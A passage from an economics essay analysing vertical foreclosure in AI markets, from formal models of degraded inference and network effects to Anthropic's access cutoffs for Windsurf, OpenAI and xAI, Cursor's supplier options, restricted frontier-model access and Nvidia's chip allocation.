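| Merger | 51.67 | 1,253 | 278 |

Under an exclusive contract, the other application maker buys from the higher-cost developer and sells less, but the efficient developer earns nothing from those sales. A merged firm would sell that rival the same number of units for just under 35 dollars each and collect 250 dollars more than under the exclusive contract. An exclusive contract would reduce the partners' joint profit by 52 dollars, while a merger would raise it by 198 dollars. A merged firm can therefore foreclose a rival that it continues to supply.

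Hart and Tirole also consider suppliers that are short of capacity. For example, a cloud company might merge with a chip maker so that scarce chips go to its own data centers. The price doesn't rise at first, since the same number of chips reach the market. But a rival cloud company that loses its supply may close, and a second chip maker that depended on that rival may then stop investing. To prevent this, the second chip maker might merge with the rival, so one merger can lead to another.

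### How well the commitment problem fits AI

The result depends on what a buyer believes when it receives an unexpected offer. Hart and Tirole assume the buyer thinks its rival's contract is unchanged. If the buyer instead assumes the rival received the same offer, the developer can keep the price at 60 dollars without excluding anyone.

Martin, Normann and Snyder tested the theory in a laboratory experiment that Rey and Tirole describe. Output was close to the monopoly level when offers were public or when the supplier owned one buyer, and was often higher when offers were secret. Participants' beliefs varied widely and on the whole fell between the two assumptions.

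Field evidence is more limited. Rey and Tirole report that the share price of Guinness, a British brewer without pubs, rose when the authorities acted against rival brewers that owned pubs, which suggests investors thought the rivals' pub ownership had been hurting Guinness. When US Steel took control of large iron ore deposits in 1905–1906, investors in railroads, which bought much of the steel, reacted as if the deal would help the railroads.

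In AI, the commitment problem seems more likely for chips and reserved computing than for tokens. Chip buyers order large quantities in advance under private terms, while developers publish their token prices, though they give some customers private discounts. The chip shortage reduces the problem for now because, as Rey and Tirole point out, a supplier known to be at full capacity can't secretly sell more. Nvidia may therefore have more reason to favor some buyers after the shortage ends.

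A rule requiring equal terms for every buyer can backfire here because it helps the supplier commit to the monopoly price.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from weakening a rival without driving it out. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rival leaves and then tries to recover the money. A rival whose costs rise cuts its output, so the other firm can immediately raise its price or win customers.

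Suppose the two application makers both buy at 20 dollars, so each earns 711 dollars. If one of them could raise the other's cost to 35 dollars, its own profit would rise to 1,003 dollars, the rival's would fall to 278, and users would pay 51.67 dollars instead of 46.67. The firm would gain even if its own cost also rose, as long as that increase was less than 7.50 dollars per unit, half the rival's increase. Salop and Scheffman (1987), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, apply the idea to vertical integration and to "overbuying" inputs, which means buying more than a firm needs so that rivals pay more.

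*Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (Ordover, Saloner and Salop, 1990) explains how a merger could harm competition even when there are two suppliers. Suppose two developers with costs of 20 dollars compete to supply two application makers. They undercut each other until the price falls to 20 dollars. One developer then merges with an application maker and stops selling to the other. The remaining developer becomes the other application maker's only supplier and raises its price to 40 dollars. The merged firm earns 1,111 dollars instead of 711, and users pay 53.33 dollars instead of 46.67.

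Hart and Tirole, and Reiffen (1992) in a comment on *Equilibrium vertical foreclosure*, objected that the merged firm wouldn't keep its promise to stay out of the input market. When its rival is paying 40 dollars for the input, the merged firm could offer it at 39, sell 14 units and raise its total profit from 1,111 to 1,355 dollars. The other developer would then lower its price, and the two would undercut each other until the price was back to 20 dollars. The merger therefore changes nothing unless the merged firm can commit to staying out.

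Ordover and colleagues replied with a different bidding process, a descending auction in which a firm that drops out can't return. They also thought any business person would consider it common sense that integrated firms treat rivals differently. Normann (2010) tested that in an experiment, reported in *Vertical Mergers, Foreclosure and Raising Rivals' Costs*. Participants played in pairs as two suppliers, and each chose a price from 1 to 9. In some pairs, one participant represented an integrated firm and earned a bonus that rose with the lower of the two prices.

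If the integrated firm stayed out by charging 7, the other supplier would do best to charge 6, and the integrated firm would earn 132 pence. But the integrated firm could earn 195 pence by charging 5 and taking the customer. Standard theory therefore predicts that both suppliers will end up charging 1, with or without integration.

Prices were significantly higher when one supplier was integrated, and the integrated suppliers competed less hard than the others, but they rarely priced themselves out of the market. Normann explains this with a theory in which people make mistakes but choose better options more often, so an added reward for high prices raises the prices they choose. Participants played only the suppliers, and a formula set the buyers' responses, so a large real customer might resist more. The experiment supports the idea that integrated suppliers charge rivals more, but it offers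 little evidence that they refuse to sell at all.

### Protecting a future monopoly

A supplier may also refuse a profitable sale today because the customer could help a competitor later. Carlton and Waldman studied this motive in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, which examines tying, or selling one product only to customers who also buy a second. If tying keeps new firms out of the market for the second product, it can also discourage them from challenging the supplier's monopoly over the first.

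*Dynamic Vertical Foreclosure* (Fumagalli and Motta, 2018) applies similar reasoning to refusals to supply. In the paper's model, an integrated monopolist faces a more efficient application maker this year and may face a more efficient developer next year. The application maker must earn enough this year to cover its startup costs.

Suppose the monopolist earns 1,600 dollars a year when it operates alone, 1,700 when one of the newcomers is active and 500 when both are. These figures are invented, but their order follows Fumagalli and Motta's assumptions. Refusing to supply the application maker costs the monopolist 100 dollars this year. Next year the new developer would have no independent application to sell through. If it stays out as a result, the monopolist earns 1,600 dollars instead of 500. If it enters anyway, it has to sell through the monopolist's own application, and the monopolist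 earns 1,700. Foreclosure is therefore most profitable when the new developer is certain to appear.

A customer can quickly become an upstream competitor, as Cursor did when it began building its own models from open-weight ones. Open-weight models also make this kind of foreclosure harder, because an application maker that is cut off can survive by using them. Fumagalli and Motta find that newcomers in two layers are harder to exclude if one firm owns both, because entering each layer makes entering the other more profitable for that firm.

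### Degrading quality when the price can't rise

A supplier that can't charge a rival more may serve it worse instead. Rey and Tirole note that when regulators cap the price of access to a network, the network's owner may delay connecting competitors or give them poor connections.

In the running example, suppose a regulator requires an integrated developer to supply its only rival application maker at cost, which is 20 dollars. The developer makes no profit on those sales and 711 dollars from its own application. If it slows the rival's service so much that users will pay 15 dollars less for it, the developer's profit rises to 1,003 dollars, the same as if it had raised the rival's cost by 15 dollars.

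Even without regulation, it can be hard for a developer to raise prices only for a rival. A developer with one public price list can't charge a competing application maker more without also charging thousands of other customers more or openly singling it out. Slower answers and tighter usage limits are harder for outsiders to notice, and the developer can often blame them on a shortage of chips.

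### Ability, incentive and effect

When competition authorities assess possible foreclosure, they usually ask whether the firm can harm its rivals by withholding or degrading the input, whether it would gain by doing so, and whether users would end up worse off. The European Commission's 2008 guidelines on non-horizontal mergers set out this approach.

A supplier's ability to harm its rivals depends mostly on what alternatives they have. A model developer can do little harm to an application maker that can quickly switch to an equally good model, but much more to one that would have to rebuild its product around a worse model.

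The incentive comes down to comparing two margins. Suppose a developer earns 8 dollars by supplying the model for each of a rival's users, and 20 dollars in total from each user of its own application. Each user the rival loses costs the developer 8 dollars. If a fraction d of those users, the diversion ratio, move to the developer's application, it gains 20d dollars for each lost user. Foreclosure therefore pays when

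20d > 8, or d > 0.4.

If the rival loses 1,000 users and 500 of them move to the developer's application, the developer gains 10,000 dollars and loses 8,000. If only 300 move, it gains 6,000 dollars and still loses 8,000. The Chicago argument is a special case. A monopolist that charges 60 dollars per unit already earns a margin of 40 dollars on each unit, whoever sells it to users, so for foreclosure to be profitable the diversion ratio would have to exceed 40/40, or one, which is impossible.

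The right diversion ratio depends on whether the developer cuts a rival off or degrades its service. Suppose the developer cuts off a rival with 1,000 users, and the rival switches to another model and keeps 800 of them. Of the 200 who leave, 100 choose the developer's application. The developer loses 8 dollars on each of the 1,000 users and gains 20 dollars on each of only 100, so it is 6,000 dollars worse off. If it instead degrades the service just enough for the same 200 users to leave, while the rival keeps buying, it loses 1,600 dollars and gains 2,000. Degrading a rival's service can therefore be profitable when cutting it off would not be.

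The calculation should also include other customers. If a developer mistreats one application maker and others leave for a rival as a result, the developer also loses 8 dollars for each of their users and gains nothing in return.

Foreclosure does not always harm users, because the merger that leads to it can also remove a markup. Suppose a monopoly developer charges two application makers 60 dollars per unit, and users pay 73.33 dollars. If the developer buys one application maker and shuts out the other, the price to users falls to 60 dollars. But if the firms had been using secret contracts with access fees, users would have been paying 46.67 dollars, and the same merger would raise the price to 60. To judge how a merger would affect users, an authority therefore has to know how the firms were charging each other beforehand.

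Hart and Tirole suggest giving the most scrutiny to mergers of large or efficient firms, and to mergers between firms that had been trading heavily with outsiders. If the merging firms already traded mostly with each other, their rivals have little to lose from the merger.

### A model of degraded inference

Gaston Besanson's *The Inference Bottleneck* applies this trade-off to AI. In the basic model, one developer sells API access to several identical application makers and runs its own application. The developer chooses the quality of inference that each one gets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality covers speed, reliability, access to features and context limits (how much text the model can take in at once).

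An application's overall quality is α times its inference quality plus 1 − α times its maker's own effort. Users choose one of the applications or none, according to a logit formula, a standard way to turn differences in quality and price into market shares. Each active application maker pays a fixed fee p for access. The elasticity η measures how strongly better inference makes application makers more likely to stay, rather than close or move to another developer.

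Let S be the market share of the developer's own application, s the share of each rival and m the developer's profit margin in its own application. The cost of quality rises with its square, at a rate set by γ. The developer keeps raising the quality of its own inference, q₀, until the users it gains are no longer worth the extra cost:

α × m × S × (1 − S) = γ × q₀.

For a rival's inference quality, q, it weighs three things. Better quality brings in more access fees because the rival is more likely to stay, but it also draws users away from the developer's application and costs money to provide. If ρ is the probability that the rival stays active, the best choice satisfies

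p × ρ × η/q − α × m × S × s = γ × q.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the quality gap:

q₀ − q = [α × m × S × (1 − S + s) − p × ρ × η/q]/γ.

The first term in the brackets is the developer's gain from improving its own service and holding back its rival's, and the last term is the fee revenue at risk. The paper's breakdown of the formula mistakenly lists the gain from holding back a rival as αmS × S, when the derivation gives αmS × s.

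The next table uses Besanson's baseline values: p is 0.15, ρ and η are 0.5 and γ is 1. It also assumes the developer's application has 40% of users and each of four rivals has 10%, perhaps because the developer's brand is better known. Logit pricing implies a margin of 1.67 for a 40% share. With that margin and α at 0.75, the developer's own inference quality is 0.30 and its rivals' is 0.17.

| Case | Own quality | Rivals' quality | Gap |
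|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Inference matters more (α = 0.9) | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Access fee doubles (p = 0.30) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Rivals leave more readily (η = 0.8) | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Quality costs more (γ = 1.5) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

A higher margin in the developer's own application has the same effect as a higher α. The gap disappears at an access fee of 0.42. A developer that earns a lot from its API therefore has good reason to treat rivals well, and a cap on API prices could make it treat them worse. Routing software that makes switching easier raises η, which also protects application makers.

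When inference quality falls, application makers also win fewer users for the same effort, so they put less effort in. Their products get worse because of both the lower inference quality and the reduced effort.

### Opening early and closing late

In a two-period extension, application makers pay to build their products around the developer's model in the first period and would have to pay to switch in the second. The developer first attracts them by giving them the same quality as its own application gets. Once they depend on the model, the developer lowers the quality until staying is only just better than leaving. If an application maker could earn $500 with another model but would spend $100 on switching, the developer can push the application maker's profit down to $400.

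Application makers that expect this may never build on the model. To attract them, a developer can promise good service in a long contract or rely on its reputation, but the extension includes neither.

Evidence of such a change would be hard to interpret. In early 2026 some developers complained that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had become worse shortly before the company released Opus 4.7. Anthropic denied that it had deliberately moved computing power elsewhere. Besanson notes that ordinary capacity limits or a change in customers' workloads could produce the same pattern, and treats deliberate degradation only as a hypothesis to test.

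If an AI assistant sends users' requests to outside tools, its owner gains by choosing its own tool even when a competitor's is somewhat better. Besanson finds that this bias grows with the owner's margin, users' inattention and the difficulty of checking where requests go. A firm may hold back from such favouritism, however. Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI, but by March 2026 it had added Anthropic's Claude as an option in several parts of its Copilot assistant.

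### What the model leaves out

The model's largest simplification is assuming a single developer, so it best fits application makers tied to one supplier. It represents their other options by a single number, η, which nobody has measured.

The access fee is also a problem, because real developers charge mainly per token, so a rival that loses users buys less from the developer. The model omits this reason to serve rivals well, so the true gap is probably smaller for otherwise similar firms.

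Besanson also uses the model to compare companies, and gets a gap of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. He describes these as a rough ranking of risk, with several inputs based on judgment. But the formula can't produce the two larger figures from the published inputs. Google's inputs are an α of 0.80, a margin of 0.40 and 20 rivals, which give at most 0.08 before subtracting the fee revenue at risk. OpenAI's inputs give at most 0.19, and only if it had a single rival.

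One problem is that the margins are shares of revenue from company accounts, while the margin in a logit model is in different units and is always above 1. The ranking also relies on a score for how many products each company owns, and that score isn't in the formula. The estimate that degraded service costs users $35–95 billion a year has even less support, since it multiplies numbers of users by an assumed loss of $8–25 each. The model helps show which conditions make degradation profitable, but it is little help in estimating how much of it any company does.

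Measuring the gap directly would be more convincing. Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a company's own application and through its API, at the same time of day, and repeating this for months to separate lasting differences from temporary shortages. This comparison would still be imperfect, because an application may add its own instructions, search tools or stored answers.

### When a rival's users make the supplier's product better

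A rival can also be worth more to a supplier than the fees it pays. *Foreclosure Incentives with Network Effects* (Johnen and Shekhar, 2026) offers authorities a way to screen mergers for this. A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable as more people use it. Some of these benefits stay with the product, as when a music service learns from its listeners and recommends songs better, while other applications in the same app store gain little. Other benefits spread more widely. When customers of the chip designer Arm report problems, Arm improves designs that all its customers use.

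In the model, a platform sells its own product and charges a competitor a fee per unit. A user who would pay r for a product without network effects gets

r + θ × (xᵢ + β × xⱼ) − Pᵢ

from buying product i, where xᵢ is the number of people using it, xⱼ the number using the other product and Pᵢ the price. The strength of the network effects is θ, and β is the share of the benefit that spreads from one product to the other.

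Without network effects, the platform always sets a fee high enough to exclude the competitor, whose identical product adds nothing. When θ is above zero, it does so if

β ≤ (3 − θ)/(4 − θ).

The platform keeps the competitor if more than a threshold share of the network benefit spreads between products, because the competitor's users then make the platform's own product more valuable. That threshold is near 75% when network effects are weak and falls to about 70% at the strongest the model allows. Johnen and Shekhar recommend stricter rules for mergers where most of the benefit stays with one product, and ordinary vertical-merger rules where most of it spreads.

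In another case, a platform steers users toward its own product without charging its competitor a fee. The platform earns nothing from the competitor's sales, so it has less reason to keep the competitor visible. The formulas imply that it hides the competitor completely unless θ is above about 0.91 and most of the benefit spreads. A company that owns an assistant and earns no fee from outside tools would be in this position, so routing bias may be more of a danger than high API prices.

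Whether an AI model developer gains by shutting out a rival application depends largely on who learns from the application's users. If the developer can train on requests from an independent coding tool, the tool improves the model for every product built on it, including the developer's own coding tool. If the tool's maker keeps the data and trains its own model, more of the benefit stays with its product, and that product's growth threatens the developer. Contracts that protect customers' data may therefore weaken a developer's reason to keep serving those customers.

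The screen probably overstates the danger for firms with good alternatives. Johnen and Shekhar assume that the competitor can't move to another platform and that both firms sell the same product. Many application makers can switch to another model, and a distinctive application may attract users that the developer's own application would never reach.

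## Model makers that compete with the developers they supply

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell model access to companies that make coding tools, and also sell their own coding tools. In 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic restricted access for a coding startup, two rival model developers and the users of some outside tools. The reported restrictions all involve Anthropic, which has also been the leading supplier of models for coding.

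### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's rule is the broadest of the three. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* allow customers to build products on Claude, but they may not use it "to build a competing product or service" or help anyone else do so without Anthropic's approval. Brookings points out that this could cover Cursor, whose coding tool competes with Claude Code. Anthropic has still supplied Cursor, so in practice it can use the clause to choose which competitors to serve.

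OpenAI and Google forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models, but not competing applications. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit using the service to "develop models that compete with the Services". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement bars customers from using its models' output to develop competing AI models. A startup could therefore build a rival to OpenAI's Codex on OpenAI's models, as long as it did not train a competing model on their output. Business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI own the code they receive but may not use it to develop competing models.

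These rules seem to have stayed the same through 2026. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* (2026), from a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that Google's September edit only updated a model's name. Anthropic's terms date from June 17, 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to them by October 2026. OpenAI's current agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, and Brookings quoted its ban on competing models in March. ConductAtlas reports that a May edit changed only the heading, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, add no rule on competing use.

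Anthropic can end a standard contract without giving a reason on 30 days' notice. It can also suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is building a competing product, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. OpenAI's 2025 agreement did not give the company a general right to end a contract without a reason, but it let OpenAI change prices on 14 days' notice, compared with 30 at Anthropic. Large customers can negotiate different terms. A startup on Anthropic's standard terms might spend a year building its product around Claude and then lose access on a month's notice.

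Neither company trains its models on business customers' data, except that OpenAI may do so if the customer agrees. Serving Cursor's users therefore does little to improve the supplier's models.

### Windsurf

Windsurf was a startup whose coding tool ran by default on a version of Claude. According to Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026), it had annualized revenue of $100 million by April 2025, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for $3 billion. In early May, news reports said they had reached a deal. In early June, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would cut off most of its direct access to Claude 3 models. Brookings' account seems to place this in April, but the news reports that Ramzanali and Rajan cite date from June 3 to June 5.

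Anthropic said it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, added that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan point to another motive, since Anthropic was building up Claude Code and Windsurf was competing for the same customers. They use the case to argue for a rule requiring model developers to treat similar customers alike.

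Later events fit Anthropic's explanation better. OpenAI's purchase fell through. In July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition, another maker of coding agents, bought the rest of the company. By November, Windsurf offered more than 20 models, including Anthropic's, and its default model was based on Claude. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to remove a competitor to Claude Code, it would have had a reason to keep Windsurf cut off under Cognition too.

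The cutoff hurt Windsurf whatever the motive, and some of its users left for other tools. It also gave other startups reason to fear that a supplier could drop them because of who might buy them. That risk could lower what OpenAI or Google would pay for a startup that depends on Claude, since the acquisition might end the startup's access to the model.

### OpenAI and xAI

In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It said OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before releasing it. According to Brookings, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare the two companies' models at coding, writing and safety. Anthropic had a commercial reason not to help a competitor improve its next model. But a developer that can't test a rival's model can't check whether its own is less safe, so a ban on such testing may harm the public.

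In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI from using Claude through Cursor. Brookings reports that xAI had used the tool to help train and test its own model. Ramzanali and Rajan call the block an abuse of Anthropic's position as a gatekeeper, because xAI was Cursor's customer, not Anthropic's. But Anthropic's terms apply to its customers' users and bar customers from helping a third party build a competing product. The dispute is therefore more about how much control a supplier should have over its customers' customers than about whether Anthropic broke its contract.

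Both decisions targeted rival model developers, so they are weaker evidence of foreclosure in applications than the Windsurf case. OpenAI lost its own access, while Cursor kept Claude but could no longer promise it to every customer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged that the company is "not perfectly good" at stopping other companies from using its models internally.

Anthropic now has more to lose from such a dispute, because it has agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, xAI's new owner. Either company can end that deal after an initial period, so each has a way to retaliate.

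### Tools that ran on Claude subscriptions

Anthropic also acted in January 2026 against outside "harnesses", programs that send a model instructions, run the code it writes and return the results. Ramzanali and Rajan cite news coverage of this from January 9. Some harnesses let people use a flat-rate Claude subscription instead of paying for each token through the API. A developer quoted by the website AI Hackers said a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices.

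In February, Anthropic told users of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to switch from subscription logins to API keys, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*. The article describes this as an update to the consumer terms, effective February 18. But Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) list an effective date of October 8, 2025, so the company may have changed its guidance rather than the terms.

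The simplest explanation is that Anthropic priced its subscriptions for people using its own products and did not want automated tools to use far more than they would. AI Hackers argues that the block pushes heavy users toward API prices or Claude Code. Both can be true, and the second raises a possible competition problem called a margin squeeze. A supplier squeezes a rival when the gap between its price for the input and its price for the finished product is too small for an efficient rival to cover its costs.

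Suppose Claude Code cost $200 a month and a heavy user used $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices. An independent tool that paid those prices and also charged $200 would lose $800 on that user. But if that user were one of ten and the other nine each used $50 worth, the average would be $145, leaving the tool $55 per user for its other costs. Whether Anthropic is squeezing rivals therefore depends on average use and on the discounts it gives them, neither of which it publishes.

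### Cursor and its suppliers

Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, when Cursor was already one of its best customers. A year later Claude Code was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $2.5 billion, according to Besanson's *The Inference Bottleneck*. Cursor's other obvious suppliers, OpenAI and Google, also have competing coding tools, Codex and Gemini Code Assist. Cursor has bought models from OpenAI, whose startup fund led an $8 million investment in Cursor's maker in 2023.

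Estimates of market share differ. The Brookings figures imply about 24% each for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, while Besanson gives Claude Code 54%. His figure may measure how much coding work runs on Anthropic's models, including work done through other companies' tools. If so, Anthropic is much stronger as a supplier of models than as a seller of coding tools.

Cursor is at a cost disadvantage when it buys at list prices. At the prices given earlier, a coding session that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 costs Cursor $3 on Sonnet 5.5. If Anthropic's gross margin on those tokens is 60%, the same session in Claude Code costs Anthropic $1.20. Anthropic's advantage is smaller than it looks when computing is scarce, because it could have sold those tokens to someone else for $3.

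Cursor has reduced its dependence on Anthropic and OpenAI with Composer 2.5, an open-weight model it adapted. It can use Composer for work that doesn't need the best available model and buy from Anthropic or OpenAI for the rest. Even if it buys most of its tokens elsewhere, having its own model strengthens its position in price negotiations. Its suppliers ban training on their models' output, which limits how Cursor can improve Composer, so its own data and the quality of open-weight models matter more.

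### Would Anthropic gain by cutting off Cursor?

Anthropic's ability to harm Cursor depends on how many users would leave if Claude disappeared from the tool or got worse, and its incentive depends on where they would go. On Brookings' figures, Claude Code would win 24/(100 − 24), or about 32%, of departing users if they chose among the remaining tools in proportion to market share. It would win at least 54% if its market share were really 54%.

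The table uses the earlier example, in which a developer earns 8 dollars for each user of a rival's application that runs on its model and 20 dollars for each user of its own application. The rival loses 200 of its 1,000 users. When capacity is scarce, the developer can sell any computing this frees to other customers at the same 8-dollar margin.

| Developer's action | Change in profit if 32% switch to its tool | If 54% switch |
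|---|---|---|
| Cuts off the rival, with spare capacity | −$6,720 | −$5,840 |
| Degrades the rival's service, with spare capacity | −$320 | +$560 |
| Does either when capacity is scarce | +$768 | +$1,296 |

When the developer has spare capacity, a cutoff loses money, as before. When capacity is scarce, the developer loses nothing by cutting off the rival, and each user who moves to its own application adds 12 dollars. A shortage can therefore make a cutoff profitable even when few users switch. It also gives the developer a legitimate reason to ration service, so its motive is harder to identify. Anthropic, for example, cited capacity when it restricted Windsurf's access.

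These margins are invented, and the calculation leaves out how other customers would react. Besanson reports that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers in early 2026 and earned about 80% of its revenue from businesses and the API. If cutting off Cursor led even a small share of those customers to move their spending elsewhere, the loss could easily exceed the gain. Other customers would be less likely to notice if Cursor's service became slightly slower, so Anthropic has a stronger incentive to degrade that service than to end it.

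### Do outside tools get worse service?

As of April 2026, nobody had published systematic measurements of whether model developers give outside tools slower or weaker service than their own. Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic favored Claude Code. Anthropic also offered Opus 4.7 to all paying customers at the same time, so independent tools did not have to wait for it. That doesn't rule out differences in speed, usage limits or how much code the model can read at once.

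An audit would need to measure the slowest responses as well as the typical ones. Suppose Claude Code and an outside tool both usually get an answer in two seconds, but the slowest 1% of answers take five seconds for Claude Code and a minute for the outside tool. If a coding task takes 100 requests and delays occur at random, the chance of at least one slow response is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Most of the outside tool's tasks would then include a one-minute wait, even though its typical response time is the same as Claude Code's.

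Besanson suggests comparing error rates, usage limits and features as well, and grouping the results by region, price plan and volume. The auditor would have to give both products the same instructions and search tools where possible. But if a developer gives its own application a useful feature that it denies to others, the auditor should count that difference rather than remove it. Outsiders also can't see large customers' private contracts, so they can't tell whether Cursor gets a lower usage limit because it is a competitor or because it paid for less capacity.

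### When the strongest model goes to partners first

A developer can also withhold its best model from competitors while selling them an older or weaker one on equal terms. In April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.7 generally available but limited the stronger Claude Mythos Preview to about 12 partners in Project Glasswing. Mythos was especially good at cybersecurity. The safety argument for restricting such a model is that attackers could use it to break into systems, while early access lets defenders find and fix weaknesses first.

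The restriction also gives those partners an advantage over companies that do similar work with a weaker model. Besanson estimates the capability gap at 25–40% on cybersecurity tests, so if Mythos scored 100, Opus 4.7 would score 60 to 75. He multiplies the gap by the share of paying customers without access, which he puts at 95%, and treats a result above 0.2 as a warning sign. That share seems too low, since a dozen partners are a tiny fraction of 300,000 business customers, but using almost 100% only raises his result from about 0.24–0.38 to 0.25–0.40.

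A rival can end this advantage by releasing an equally capable model. Besanson's argument that the advantage lasts as long as the developer withholds its model, regardless of competition from generally available models, is therefore too strong. The benefit to partners is probably largest in the first few months, before a rival releases such a model.

Published access criteria and a path to general release help distinguish a safety restriction from an attempt to exclude competitors. Besanson proposes both, and wants the criteria to admit every company with a comparable legitimate need. Another sign is whether the developer uses the model in its own products while competitors cannot.

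| What to check | Fits a safety reason | Fits exclusion | Mythos in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for access | The same rule for every company with a similar need | Competitors fail to get access for commercial reasons | Anthropic published a purpose and admitted Google and Microsoft |
| Path to general release | Technical conditions and regular reviews | No conditions, or conditions that keep changing | Anthropic committed to a broad release once it had safeguards |
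| Developer's own products | They also do without the model, or use it only for the stated purpose | They use it to win customers from companies without access | Besanson does not cover this |

Besanson concludes that Mythos met his conditions for a safety exception. The best evidence for this is that Anthropic admitted Google and Microsoft, which gave direct competitors something valuable. A published purpose is weaker evidence because publishing one requires giving up much less. But admitting two very large competitors does not show that smaller security companies with the same need had a fair chance.

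The timing of a general release is harder to interpret. If Anthropic released a restricted model soon after a competitor offered something similar, the restriction could have been for commercial advantage or for safety, because withholding the model would have less safety benefit once attackers could use the competitor's. It would be more suspicious if Anthropic met its published safety conditions and still kept the model from companies that competed with its own applications.

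Some restricted models raise less of a concern. For example, Google offers Gemini Deep Think mainly to customers on more expensive plans, which a competing application maker may be able to afford. That company couldn't pay to join a program that admits only chosen partners. Charging more is a poor safety measure, though, since a well-funded attacker can pay too.

### Where a developer can turn

A coding tool that loses Claude can switch to OpenAI's or Google's models, which Brookings considered equally capable for coding in early 2026. Both companies have competing tools, so they too might prefer not to supply it. But if one refuses, the other can win the business. The tool maker would lose access to every leading closed model only if all three developers refused, and each would give up revenue by refusing. Their published bans on competing models do not require them to refuse an application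 maker.

Switching models still takes work. Most firms that use several models rely mainly on one, so a company that has tested a second model may not be ready to move its whole product in five days, as Windsurf had to. A cutoff would hurt most in the few months after a major release, when the leading developer's market power is greatest. Ramzanali and Rajan call this pattern of short-lived leaders a "serial monopoly".

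Open-weight models offer more protection because a developer can't withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. The best one was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). That makes them a usable alternative for many tasks, which limits how badly a supplier can treat a customer. If users would pay 10 dollars less for a coding tool running an open-weight model, and that model cost the tool maker as much as the supplier's, a supplier that made its service 11 dollars worse would lose the tool maker as a customer. Open-weight models are usually much cheaper, so a smaller drop in quality would be enough to make the tool maker switch.

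A three-month delay matters more in coding than in routine work such as sorting emails. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, which suggests that many of its customers want the latest capabilities. Brookings also reports that large companies had made little use of Chinese open-weight models for software built in-house, while startups were more willing to use them. An independent toolmaker that sells mainly to large companies may therefore find it harder to leave a closed supplier than its engineers' test results suggest.

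The protection also depends on the license and on future releases. Ramzanali and Rajan note that some open-weight developers, including Meta, attach license terms that they could use to treat customers differently. A developer can also keep its next model closed. The copy on a tool maker's servers would keep working, but it would fall further behind with each competing release.

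## Access to chips, cloud capacity and distribution

An application maker that swaps a closed model for an open-weight one still needs chips to run it and a way to reach users. Nvidia, a few cloud companies and the owners of phone operating systems, messaging services and search engines control much of that access. Any of them could harm a rival that has poor alternatives, and would profit if enough of the rival's business moved to it. But a shortage of chips or cloud capacity can also leave a customer without either, even when no supplier wants to exclude it.

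### Who gets scarce chips

Nvidia (2025) announced with its November results that "cloud GPUs are sold out". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the accelerators Nvidia sells. Demand still exceeded supply in 2026. A seller with too few chips can raise its price until the extra buyers give up, or it can keep the price lower and choose among buyers. It might fill orders by date, favor buyers who committed early, or favor those with the buildings and electricity to use the chips at once.

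Choosing which buyers get chips gives the seller power that the price alone doesn't show. Suppose, in the running example, that there are only enough chips for 15 units of the service, so users pay 85 dollars per unit. If the chip maker charges competing buyers 60 dollars per unit, those who get chips make 25 dollars on each unit and the others make nothing. The chip maker can then demand something in return for supplying chips for one more unit, such as the purchase of another product for up to 25 dollars more than it is worth to the buyer.

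US Justice Department officials are asking whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, which summarizes a Reuters report. Nvidia could have collected the same money by raising its chip price, so it would need a further motive for such a tie, such as weakening rival makers of networking equipment. The motive could also be innocent if the products work better together.

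Reuters' *Nvidia gets subpoena from US DoJ, Bloomberg News reports* (2024) describes an older concern among officials that Nvidia penalized buyers who did not use its chips exclusively. New Straits Times (2024) reported that Nvidia denied having received a subpoena. Penalizing buyers this way could be very effective in a shortage. Suppose a cloud company needs 1,000 chips, and Nvidia will supply all of them if the company buys exclusively from Nvidia but only 800 if it also buys from AMD. If AMD can deliver just 100, the company would end up with 900 chips by using both suppliers, so it would do better to stay with Nvidia even if AMD's chips are cheaper.

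A seller that can fill only 60% of its orders cannot give every buyer its full order, so a small allocation is not evidence of a penalty. To show that a seller penalizes buyers for using a rival's chips, investigators would need to compare buyers that did and did not use them, but that ordered at the same time and were equally ready to install the seller's chips. Nobody has published such a comparison.

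The Justice Department's investigation began under President Biden and has since expanded to several of Nvidia's deals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

| Nvidia's deal | Documented | Reported question or concern |
|---|---|---|
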